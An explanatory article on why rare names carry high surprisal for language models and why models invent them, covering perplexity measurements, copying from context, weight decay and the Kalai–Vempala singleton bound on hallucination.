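# Why rare names are hard for language models to predict and easy for them to invent

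## What surprisal, named entities and hallucination mean

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Chatbots use such models to write one piece at a time. Names are among the hardest pieces for models to predict, and models often make them up. The words "The 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature went to" make it almost certain that a name comes next, but they don't contain the name. A model that learned the fact in training can supply it, but one that didn't can still supply a name, and the sentence will look the same either way.

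Names therefore matter to researchers who study how well models predict text and to those who study why models state falsehoods. Both groups want to know how much harder names are to predict than other words, and why errors are concentrated among people and places that rarely appear in the training data. Practical questions include whether a model has memorised a book if it fills in a name that nobody could guess from the passage, whether a low probability is a sign of an invented name, and how a benchmark should score a model that guesses.

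### Predicting the next token

Models read and predict tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which could plausibly continue with "blue" or "clear" but not "refrigerator". A model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. As Jumelet (2024) describes in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, the program generates text by drawing a token from this distribution, adding it to the text, and repeating the process with a new distribution for the next position. If it draws a wrong name, that name becomes part of the context for every later token.

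Surprisal turns the probability of a token w into a cost:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | context)

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability 1/64 has 6 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. A token isn't surprising just because it is a name. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is", after which a model with enough world knowledge assigns "Paris" a higher probability than "Tokyo". *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) points out that high surprisal may mean that the text is informative or that the model failed to anticipate something predictable.

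Entropy is the surprisal to expect at a position, on average, before seeing the token:

H = −Σ P(w | context) · log₂ P(w | context)

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate entropy with a race of eight horses. The favourite has a probability of 1/2, the next three have 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and four outsiders have 1/64 each. The entropy is 2 bits, compared with 3 if all eight had equal chances. A win for one of the outsiders has a surprisal of 6 bits, which is higher than the entropy because entropy averages surprisal over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

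Perplexity converts the average surprisal over a text back into a number of options:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Jurafsky and Martin use a toy language of three colour words and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89, because each of the four reds has a surprisal of only about a third of a bit.

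### One surname and four quantities

In this invented example, a model has to continue the sentence "The chemist who discovered the compound in 1931 was Harold". Suppose that every surname is a single token. (Many real ones take several, and Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* that surprisal depends on the unit counted.) Two hundred common surnames share 80% of the probability equally, so each has a 0.4% chance, or a surprisal of about 8 bits. The remaining 20% is split equally among 2,000 rarer surnames, which have a 0.01% chance each, or about 13.3 bits. The chemist's true surname is one of the rarer ones.

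| Quantity | Value in the example | What one needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the true name | about 13.3 bits | the model's probabilities and the true name |
| Entropy at the position | about 9 bits (a perplexity near 520) | the model's probabilities alone |
| Surprisal of the name the model writes | about 8 bits, four times in five | the model's probabilities and its output |
| Whether the written name is correct | almost certainly not | the output and a source for the truth |

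Each common surname is forty times as likely as the true one, so the model will almost certainly write a wrong name, and that name will usually have about 5 bits less surprisal than the right one. A check that flags improbable names as errors would therefore be more likely to flag the right name than the wrong one.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct name either. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature, when the winner was Jon Fosse. With invented probabilities of 95% for Murakami, 2% for Fosse and the rest scattered over other names, the entropy is low and the wrong name has a surprisal of less than a tenth of a bit. The correct name has a surprisal of 5.6 bits, far less than the chemist's name had.

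The two cases also differ in how many tokens the model gives a higher probability than the correct one. The count is 1 for Fosse and 200 for the chemist. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses this count as a second measure alongside probability.

Real distributions are less even than the assumed two hundred equal shares. When models name fictional characters, they favour a few names, and these are mostly not the names that parents favour. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) compares the output of 19 models with civil registries. In every language but French, the five most common generated names and the five most common registered names did not overlap. In French, Leo led both lists, with 16.6% of the generated characters and 0.7% of the registered births.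 Fictional characters have no true names, so these figures describe only which names models tend to write.

### Rare tokens and rare entities

A named entity is anything that a proper name can refer to, such as Isaac Newton or the University of Turin. Bosco (2024) notes in *Named Entity Recognition* that the term often also covers dates, times and prices. An entity is rare if it seldom appears in the training data. Researchers usually have to estimate how often it appears from a stand-in such as page views. A token is rare if its string of letters seldom appears in the training data. These two kinds of rarity are easy to confuse, but one often occurs without the other.

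An obscure chemist called John Smith is a rare entity with a name made of common tokens. "Smith" is easy to predict after "John", whether or not the model has learned anything about him. Barack Obama is the opposite, a famous entity with a rare name. *You are grounded!* (2020) pairs given names with their famous bearers, such as Barack with Obama and Mahatma with Gandhi. Few people have these names, but the first part nearly determines the second. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) reports a similar effect within names that span several tokens, where models easily predict the later tokens once they have the first.

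Researchers who count strings to estimate how well models know people have to account for names that several people share. One test in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) concerned birthdays. The researchers counted how often each two-word name occurred in about 3.6 billion words of web text and used the counts to build four sets of 100 names. A count for "John Smith" would combine many men, so they kept only names that lead directly to one person's Wikipedia page rather than to a list of namesakes. They also matched the birth dates across the sets so that no set had easier dates than another.

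Without such a filter, a name may not determine which entity it refers to. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes an AI agent that checked whether pairs of matched names referred to the same thing. It mostly declined to give a final verdict on obscure entities and on names that several people or places share. When it did give one, its few disagreements with the reference labels mostly involved namesakes, such as two villages with the same name.

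### Why context seldom identifies the individual

According to Jumelet, predicting a word depends on whether it fits the grammar, whether its meaning suits the context (cats are more likely to meow than to bark), and what the speaker is trying to convey. These factors are good for narrowing down the kind of word. In the sentence about the chemist, they show that a surname comes next, probably an English-language one, but hundreds of surnames still fit.

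Names are difficult for language models because of how they refer. A common noun names a class, while a proper noun refers directly to one unique entity, according to *The Processing Differences between Chinese Proper Nouns and Common Nouns*. Knowing that a man makes and sells bread is therefore enough to call him a baker, but not to work out that his surname is Baker. People have a similar difficulty, known as the Baker-baker paradox. *Modulation of proper name recall by transcranial direct current stimulation* says that people find it much harder to recall that someone's surname is Baker than that someone is a baker. The word is the same in both cases, so its frequency can't explain the gap. The paradox isolates the relevant property, which is that a name has few links to anything else one knows about its bearer. It doesn't prove anything about language models, since human recall is not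 next-token prediction.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea mathematically as "arbitrary facts". It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of every other answer. Learning a thousand people's birthdays then doesn't help with predicting the next person's. Names are not quite this arbitrary, since surnames cluster by region and first names by generation, but these clusters are far too coarse to pick out one chemist. A language model therefore has to rely on having seen the fact, preferably often, as it has with Einstein's birthday, which large models seldom get wrong.

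Whether more training could help depends on why the model is uncertain. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) separates uncertainty that comes from a model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty in the input itself. More data can reduce only the first. The chemist's surname is an example of the first kind. The name of a minor character in an unpublished novel is an example of the second, because the novelist could have picked almost any name and the passage may hold no clue.

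### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination, in the broad sense, is a plausible but false or unsupported statement by a model. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title that was believable but wrong.

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. Liu and colleagues trace the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. In work on summarisation, it came to cover anything the source document doesn't support, even if it happens to be true. It later came to mean factual error in general. They propose stating the reference first, then calling a claim a hallucination if it is false relative to that reference. This helps with cases such as Sherlock Holmes's address, because "221B Baker Street" is correct relative to the stories even though there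 is no such resident in the real world.

A second dispute is whether a model must state an error confidently for it to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for errors that a model states without any sign of doubt. They audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own paper had done so.

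Kim and colleagues also divide confident errors into two kinds by rephrasing the question, or changing the instructions or sampling settings, and checking whether the model ever gives the right answer. If it does, the model had the knowledge and failed to use it. If it never does, the model probably lacks the knowledge or can't retrieve it, though another rephrasing might still have worked. This test is useful for names because a single wrong answer looks the same in both cases.

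A grader can also mark a correct name wrong. If it compares strings, it will reject "Samuel Clemens" when the answer key has only "Mark Twain". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the general point that a failed exact match does not by itself establish a hallucination.

Abstention is declining to answer or saying that one doesn't know, and it can be partial. *Know Your Limits* (2024) counts a reply as partial abstention if it disclaims knowledge and then gives an answer anyway. When the answer is a name, the grader must choose how to score a reply that contains both an admission of ignorance and a name that may be wrong.

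A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match outcomes, so that the claims it gives 70% are true about 70% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that calibration is separate from accuracy, and the chemist example shows the difference. Suppose that among many such chemists, each of the 200 common surnames turns up 0.4% of the time and each of the rarer ones 0.01%. The model's probabilities are then perfectly calibrated, but if it always writes a surname, it is wrong at least 99.6% of the time.

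Calibration also depends on which measure of confidence is used. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. Good calibration on one doesn't imply good calibration on another, and ordinary users never see the token probabilities. Calibration can also change during training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards.

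*BAS* (2026) reports results for five models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The models were overconfident, and the average gap between their reported confidence and their accuracy was typically 60 to 90 percentage points. A statistical correction fitted on a separate set of questions reduced the gap to low single digits. The correction rescales the confidence figures but doesn't change the answers, so it doesn't fix wrong names.

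## How much surprisal names carry in running text

The surname's surprisal of 13.3 bits in the chemist example was an assumption. Measurements on real text are scarcer. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) reports the most useful ones, from testing an older model on news about events that happened after the model was trained. Words that were new to the model, many of them names, had about 9.4 bits of surprisal at their first mention in an article, roughly twice the average for all words. At a second mention soon afterwards, they had about 6.2 bits.

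No published study appears to give the equivalent figure for a recent large model with proper nouns and common nouns counted separately. Most measure something close to it, such as the difference between two models, the change over time, or the perplexity of a name in isolation.

### Names among the other word classes

Linguists distinguish open word classes, such as nouns, which keep gaining members, from closed ones, such as pronouns, which hardly ever do. Names belong to an open class, which limits how well a model can predict them from the class alone. If a model identifies the class of the next token but has no other information about it, it can give each of the class's V members a probability of 1/V, so the surprisal is log₂ V bits whichever one comes. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) uses this argument to show that a model that identifies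 the class need never do worse than the best possible predictor by more than log₂ V bits. This limit is 1 bit for a choice between "he" and "she" and about 11 bits for the 2,200 surnames in the chemist example.

Li and Merrill's experiment comes closest to breaking down surprisal by word class for a recent, fairly large model. They compared two models, each with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Olmo 3 is a transformer, the most common design for language models, which uses information from earlier tokens through attention. Olmo Hybrid combines attention with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text. Li and Merrill ran both models on the same books, news, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers, and recorded the surprisal of every token under each model.

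The hybrid did better on most kinds of word. Its average advantage was 0.055 bits per token on content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and 0.034 bits on function words, such as "the" and "of". These are gaps between two models, so they don't measure how hard either class is to predict. The study also groups proper nouns with common nouns, but its tagging scheme labels them separately, so a breakdown for names should be possible with the same data.

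Wang and Cho (2015), in *Larger-Context Language Modelling with Recurrent Neural Network*, gave a small recurrent model information about the sentences before the one it was predicting. Predictions of nouns, adjectives and verbs improved the most as the number of earlier sentences grew. Wang and Cho think this happened because the model had picked up the document's theme. Knowing the theme would help to predict "goalkeeper" in a football report, but it would help less to predict the goalkeeper's name. The model also received each earlier sentence as a set of word counts, so some of the gain may have come from repeated words, and repetition matters a great deal for predicting names.

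### Names that enter the news after training

Lazaridou and colleagues studied how quickly a language model goes out of date. They trained a transformer with 287 million parameters on news articles up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. They trained a second model on the same amount of text, but included other articles from the test years. The outdated model had a per-word perplexity of 22.45, about 6% higher than the up-to-date model's 21.11.

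Broken down by part of speech, this increase grew fastest for proper nouns and numbers. The outdated model did badly on political names such as "Bolsonaro", "Pompeo" and "Khashoggi", whose roles in the news changed during the test years. Common nouns accounted for most of the overall decline in performance, but only because there are so many of them.

The result is a ratio of two models' perplexities, and a given ratio always corresponds to the same number of added bits. A 10% increase adds 0.14 bits to the average surprisal whether the perplexity rises from 10 to 11 or from 1,000 to 1,100. The result therefore shows that the model's predictions of names became outdated faster than its predictions of other words, but not how much surprisal names had to begin with.

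Another part of the study reports absolute levels for what Lazaridou and colleagues call emerging new words. These are words that occurred at least 50 times in the test articles but were either absent from the training data or at least five times less frequent there. There were 287 such words, with 87,636 mentions in total. Many are names, such as "Ardern", the surname of the New Zealand prime minister who took office in late 2017. Others aren't names of people or places, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. The table converts the perplexities of these words into average surprisal. The last column is for the same model when it keeps learning from the test articles as it reads them, through small parameter updates.

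| Words in the test articles | Perplexity | Average surprisal | Average surprisal with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 22 | 4.5 bits | 4.5 bits |
| Emerging new words, all mentions | 110 | 6.8 bits | 6.1 bits |
| First mention in an article | 695 | 9.4 bits | 8.5 bits |
| Second mention, first still in memory | 76 | 6.2 bits | 5.5 bits |
| Second mention, first no longer in memory | 2,719 | 11.4 bits | 10.5 bits |

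These figures are per word. When the model splits a word into several tokens, the word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, so a long name doesn't look easier just because it has more tokens.

At first mention, a new word is on average about 31 times less probable than a typical word in the same articles. Updating the model lowers surprisal at first mention by nearly a bit, but lowers the average over all words by only about 0.02 bits. New words are a small share of the text, so even a large improvement on them barely changes overall perplexity.

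Lazaridou and colleagues found that larger models went out of date in the same way, and that a model with more recent training data could outperform one that was 60% larger but lacked that data. We would expect this if the difficulty is missing facts, because adding parameters can't give a model the name of someone who became prominent after its training ended.

The emerging words are an imperfect stand-in for rare names. They were rare in training but common in the news by the time of the test, and the name of a person mentioned in only one article may be harder or easier to predict. The model is also small and old by current standards, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to recent models. The large difference between first and second mentions is more likely to apply, because it comes from something transformers generally do well.

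### Copying a name from earlier in the text

A transformer can predict a name the second time it appears in a text, even if it didn't learn the name in training. At each position, attention compares the current context with earlier positions and brings in information from those that match. If an article has already mentioned "Jacinda Ardern" and the word "Jacinda" comes up again, the model can find the earlier "Jacinda" and raise the probability of the word that followed it, "Ardern". In Li and Merrill's example, once a text has mentioned the "National Hamburger Association of America" in full, "National Hamburger Association of" almost determines the next word.

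Li and Merrill also have evidence that attention is responsible. They looked at tokens that complete a five-token sequence found earlier in the text. On these, the hybrid's advantage over the transformer fell to 8% of its average over all tokens. Both models can use attention to copy these tokens, so other mechanisms should help little. Among smaller, one-billion-parameter models, one without attention was consistently worse on these tokens, by about 0.14 to 0.29 bits, although its overall average was close to the transformer's.

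A model can copy a name only if the earlier mention is still available. The model in the news study could use only a limited stretch of preceding text, and when the first mention fell outside it, the second had an average surprisal of 11.4 bits. That is higher than at first mention, although losing the earlier mention should only make the name as hard to predict as it was the first time. The difference probably arises because the two rows cover different cases. When a name returns only after a long gap, the text in between was probably about something else, which makes the name harder to predict. Recent models can use much more preceding text, so a name has to be absent for much longer before its earlier mention becomes unavailable.

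Even with the first mention in memory, the second still had 6.2 bits. Perfect copying would bring it close to zero if the model knew that a name was about to come and which one. In running text it usually knows neither. The surprisal of a name splits into two parts:

surprisal(name) = surprisal(some name comes next) + surprisal(this name, given that a name comes next)

Suppose the next word has a one in eight chance of being a name, and a name in that position has a one in eighty chance of being this particular one. The surprisal is then 3 bits for a name coming next and 6.3 bits for which name it is, or 9.3 in total. Now suppose the article has introduced four people, each equally likely to come up again. The second part drops to 2 bits, but the first is still 3, because the writer could still have used a pronoun or another kind of word. The total is 5 bits. These numbers are invented, and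 Lazaridou and colleagues don't report the two parts separately, but the example shows why a repeated name can remain harder to predict than the average word.

Choosing among the names already in a text can be difficult too. In another of Li and Merrill's tests, a passage introduced two people of the same gender and gave each an attribute. After some filler text, the model had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who had a particular attribute. At intermediate distances, the transformer favoured the wrong name more often than the right one, while the hybrid stayed above chance at every distance. Both names were in the context and equally available for copying, so the transformer's problem was keeping track of who was who. The passages were short templates, and stories or news articles usually offer more clues.

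### The first token and the rest

The first token of a multi-token name usually carries most of the name's surprisal, because few continuations remain plausible once the model has seen the opening. The table shows the total and average surprisal after each token of an invented four-token name.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Total so far | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 9.97 bits | 9.97 bits | 9.97 bits |
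| Second | 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 10.97 bits | 5.48 bits |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 11.12 bits | 3.71 bits |
| Fourth | 0.99 | 0.01 bits | 11.13 bits | 2.78 bits |

The first token accounts for about 90% of the total. Each later token adds a little to the total but lowers the average, so the name averages 2.8 bits per token, well below the 4.5 bits of an ordinary word in the news study. The model gave the name a probability of less than one in two thousand, but the low average makes the name look easy to predict.

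Per-token averages can also rank two names in the wrong order. Suppose a second name is a single token with a probability of 1/64, so its total and average surprisal are both 6 bits. Its average is more than twice that of the first name, even though the second name is about 35 times as probable.

If a surname begins with a piece that many surnames share, such as "Mc", the first token may be fairly easy to predict and the next may carry most of the name's surprisal. Summing surprisal over the whole name is safer for comparing names, because the total doesn't depend on which tokens are hard to predict. Anyone who uses token probabilities to look for invented names must also choose between the sum, the average and the least probable token.

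Epure and Hennequin (2021), in *Probing Pre-trained Auto-regressive Language Models for Named Entity Typing and Recognition*, came across the averaging effect while working with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They computed the perplexity of each name in long lists of people, places and organisations from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. The mean perplexity tended to fall as the number of tokens rose. Some of the long names with low perplexity were obscure foreign ones, such as that of the French village L'Hospitalet-près-l'Andorre. Given the name as far as "prè", GPT-2 assigned the final "s" of "près" a probability of 0.993, a surprisal of about 0.01 bits. It had probably learned how such a word continues without learning anything about the village.

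The researchers wanted to find out which names GPT-2 had memorised, but a test based on perplexity would have tended to pick out names simply for being long. They replaced it with two checks on individual tokens. For a word with several tokens, the first check uses the probability of the last token to judge whether GPT-2 knows the word. The second takes the lowest probability at the start of any new word, such as "Britain" after "Great", so that easy tokens can't hide a hard one, however many there are.

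A first name can also make the surname easy to predict, as with "Presley" after "Elvis" in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*. The study adds up the surprisal of the tokens within each word but treats the first name and surname as separate words, so an average over the words in names mixes first words that are hard to predict with later words that are easy to predict.

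The study mainly compared surprisal with the time people take to read each word, using 17 models with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. For the nouns and adjectives it singled out, average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower in the largest models than in the smallest. For modal verbs such as "could", the difference was less than 1 bit. Names were among the words on which larger models had especially low surprisal, which made the models increasingly underestimate how long people took to read them.

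Larger models therefore do get better at names, but this need not conflict with the news study, because the two studies test different things. A larger model can store more of the names and word pairs in its training data, and famous pairs like Elvis Presley are likely to be there. The reading-time comparison also left out fictional characters' names in one of its two text collections, which removed some of the names a model would be least able to know in advance.

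### Central entities and rare entities

In *Expect the Unexpected?*, Lin and Zeldes (2026) tested whether the main people and things in a text are easier to predict than those mentioned in passing, as one might expect given that the text keeps returning to them. They used about 70,000 mentions of entities in English texts of 16 kinds, from academic articles to conversations. They scored each entity's importance from 0 to 5 by counting how many of five summaries of the text mentioned it, and measured surprisal with DistilGPT-2, a reduced version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters.

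Entities that appeared in at least one summary had slightly higher surprisal than the rest. The difference was about 0.1 of the standard deviation among entities within one text. This effect is very small, and it is weak evidence about names because each entity's score averages over all of its mentions, which can be proper names, descriptions or pronouns. For example, a story may mention its main character once by full name and fifty times as "she".

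The effect also changes direction in a second analysis. When Lin and Zeldes controlled for where a mention occurs, how long it is and whether it contains other mentions, surprisal was 0.047 standard deviations lower for each additional point of importance. This contradicts their abstract, where they write that important entities are more surprising even after such controls. The direction evidently depends on which variables are controlled for, so the study doesn't settle whether important entities are harder or easier to predict.

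Averaging over tokens explains some of this sensitivity. In Lin and Zeldes's example, the phrase "The tips of the noses of the aardvarks" has an average surprisal of 5.23 out of context, while the single word "People" has 8.12. The phrase has at least eight tokens, so its total surprisal is above 41, but words like "of" and "the" lower the average. Among their control variables, whether a mention contains another mention mattered most, followed by the mention's length. Both mattered far more than the entity's importance.

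Their other experiments tested whether an entity makes the text around it easier to predict. They placed a word or phrase from a document before each sentence in that document, as in "Discrimination:" or "Psychologists:", and measured the sentence's surprisal. After the most important entities, sentences were on average 0.35 standard deviations less surprising than the document's mean. After entities that no summary mentioned, they were about average. A topic or name can therefore be hard to predict and still make the rest of the text easier to predict. The effect was smallest in conversations, video blogs and Reddit posts, where the subject changes often.

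An entity's prominence in a text is different from how well known it is in the world. The benchmark *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) deals with the latter. It draws entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sorts them by how many statements Wikidata holds about each. Well-known or "head" entities include London and Google. Long-tail entities, such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel, fall below a cutoff for their category and have a Wikipedia page in only one of English, Italian and Spanish.

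Draetta and colleagues then computed the perplexity of each name under six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Long-tail names had higher perplexity in all six, and the difference was statistically significant in most. Perplexity reflects the average surprisal per token, so if long-tail names also tend to have more tokens, the difference in total surprisal would be even larger.

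The models saw only the name, however, with no sentence around it. The test measures how familiar the string is, and it can't separate a rare entity from a rare name. An obscure John Smith would have low perplexity. Doğan Güzel is rare in both senses, at least in mostly English training data. The result supports the claim that the names of little-known entities are less familiar to models on average, but it doesn't show how much surprisal those names have in an article.

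A second set of perplexities in the same paper is less consistent. Draetta and colleagues had the models turn database entries, such as a person's place of birth, into sentences, then measured the sentences' perplexity. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's English sentences, perplexity was 93 for long-tail entities and 59 for well-known ones, a difference of about two thirds of a bit per token. The larger Gemma model showed the opposite pattern, with 330 for long-tail and 397 for well-known entities in English, and a wider gap in the same direction in Italian. These averages cover every token in a sentence, so they also reflect wording and grammar and are a poor guide to the surprisal of the names themselves.

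### How training choices affect infrequent tokens

Some of the difficulty with rare names comes from how developers train models. A common technique called weight decay adds a penalty for large parameters to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

training objective = average surprisal + λ × (sum of the squared parameters)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers use weight decay because it tends to make training more stable, but it can also make infrequent tokens harder to predict. To predict a token well, a model needs parameters large enough to distinguish it from the others. The resulting improvement in average surprisal easily outweighs the penalty for a token that occurs thousands of times, but it is tiny for one that occurs twice, so the sum of the two terms may be lower if the parameters stay small.

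Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) tested this in *The Fair Language Model Paradox* by training models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using different strengths of weight decay. They calculated average surprisal in two ways. The usual average counts every occurrence, so common tokens dominate it. The balanced average takes the mean for each distinct token and then averages those means, so a token that occurs twice counts as much as "the".

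As weight decay (λ) rose from 0 to 0.5, the usual average increased by about 10% and the balanced average by about 36%. At λ = 1, the usual average was a third higher than without weight decay, while the balanced average had more than doubled, from 0.10 to 0.24 bits. Almost all the increase came from infrequent tokens, and the most common ones hardly changed. A developer who tracked only the usual average could easily miss the effect on infrequent tokens.

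Pinto and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to think that longer training wouldn't remove the problem. In a simplified model, training ignores a token entirely if the number of times it occurs, n, is small enough:

n ≤ λ²N² × (V − 1)/V

N is the number of predictions in the training data and V is the vocabulary size. For a large vocabulary, the limit is close to (λN)². If λN is 10, the model never learns tokens that occur 100 times or fewer, and doubling λ raises the limit to 400. The derivation describes the best possible solution to the training objective, so the limit doesn't result from stopping training too early. It assumes that the internal representation of each context can be set freely and that these representations have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Real models don't meet these conditions, so the formula is better for explaining the direction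 of the effect than for calculating a cutoff.

A more serious limitation for the question of names is that the experiments measured only the training reviews, which the models had been trained on so thoroughly that they predicted almost 99% of the tokens correctly. The results therefore show that weight decay makes infrequent tokens harder to memorise, but not how much it raises the surprisal of names in new text. The experiments also measured the effect on rare tokens, not directly on rare entities.

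Surprisal also depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. With a larger vocabulary, more words get their own token instead of being split into pieces. According to *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), this lowers the surprisal of the 2,500 most frequent words and raises that of the 20,000 rarest, both in a model with 85 million parameters and in one with 450 million. Average surprisal still falls because frequent words make up most of any text.

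## Why facts seen once in training lead to errors

A language model uses the same probabilities to predict text and to write it. In the chemist example, spreading the probability over many surnames was sensible for prediction because the true surname kept a small share, but it made a wrong name almost certain when the model had to write one. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, for some kinds of fact, a model that predicts text well must also write falsehoods. We can estimate how often by counting the facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

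The theorem describes base models, which have learned to predict a large body of text (pretraining) but have had no further training as assistants.

### Facts that nothing else predicts

Kalai and Vempala separate systematic facts, which follow from a rule, from arbitrary ones, which don't follow from anything else in the data. "572 < 120523" is a systematic fact. Few people can ever have written it, but a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that it is true. Birthdays and the names of people's thesis advisers are arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala's own example of an arbitrary fact is that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews.

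The sandwich sentence also shows that probabilities useful for prediction can produce false statements when a program writes with them. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" is useful, even though it has no information about what anyone ate. A program that composes whole sentences of this kind from the same probabilities will produce mostly false ones, because most combinations of person, dish, place and day never happened.

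The theorem covers arbitrary facts in general, and names are only one kind. It applies to a name when the name answers a question whose answer can't be inferred from the rest of the training data.

### Estimating what the training data missed

If arbitrary facts can't be worked out, the model can learn only those in its training data. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War can estimate how many facts are missing from that data without a list of them.

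Suppose the training data contains 10,000 statements about who supervised whose thesis, and 2,000 of them state a fact that occurs only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen probability is the number of singletons divided by the number of statements:

2,000 / 10,000 = 20%

Another statement drawn from the same source would have about a 20% chance of stating a fact not in the data.

If we pick one of the 10,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that it is one of the 2,000 singletons, whose facts don't appear in the other 9,999 statements. Statement 10,001 is in almost the same position relative to the first 10,000, so the chance that its fact is new is also about 20%.

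The 20% is a share of statements, which can differ a lot from the share of people. If the other 8,000 statements were about 2,000 well-known academics, half of the 4,000 people in the data would be singletons, but the singleton rate would still be 20%.

The errors in the theorem come from facts that never appeared in training. The model may have memorised every singleton. Singletons matter because a large number of them suggests that many other facts are missing, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to find more.

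Some facts appear only once even in a training set the size of the web. Kalai and Vempala point to the minutes of public meetings and similar posts, which contain unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which reduces the number of times some facts appear. In many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear once stays about the same as the collection grows.

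### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Facts missing from the training data account for about 20% of the statements in real text. A calibrated model therefore has to give about 20% of its probability to statements that weren't in its training data, because the ones that were make up only about 80% of the text. Among the unseen statements, false ones vastly outnumber true ones and the model can't tell them apart, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

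With the small corrections included, the result is:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The hallucination rate is the share of the model's unprompted statements that are false. Here n is the number of training documents, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and e^(−s) is an upper limit on the ratio of true to false statements among the plausible ones. In the thesis example, with a 5% chance of failure, the last term is about 0.054. If there are a million false statements for every true one, the e^(−s) term is negligible, and a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate at least 14.6% of the time. With a million documents and the same singleton rate, the minimum would be about 19.5%.

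In this formula, a model is miscalibrated if the statements to which it gives some particular probability have a different average probability in real text. Calibration is a weak requirement, since a model that gave every plausible statement an equal probability would meet it while being wrong almost all the time. The bound is a minimum error rate, and a calibrated model can do far worse.

However, no general proof could raise the minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models far above the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that memorises the training facts. If the singleton rate is about 20%, the program repeats a memorised fact 80% of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. It is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more than 20% of the time.

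The bound applies separately to each type of fact. Kalai and Vempala guess that half of all posts about who ate what might be singletons, which would imply a hallucination rate of about half. Few references to books and articles should be singletons, because even an uncited paper usually appears on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. The theorem therefore can't explain invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one cause, since a model has to store references alongside everything else it learns. Invented names could have the same cause when the true name appeared several times in training.

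### From writing to judging validity

Kalai and colleagues later derived a more general result by comparing writing with a task that ought to be easier, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. In this test, half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The model's mistakes on the test limit how well it can write:

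error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − miscalibration

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. Miscalibration is now the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the frequency of those statements in real text.

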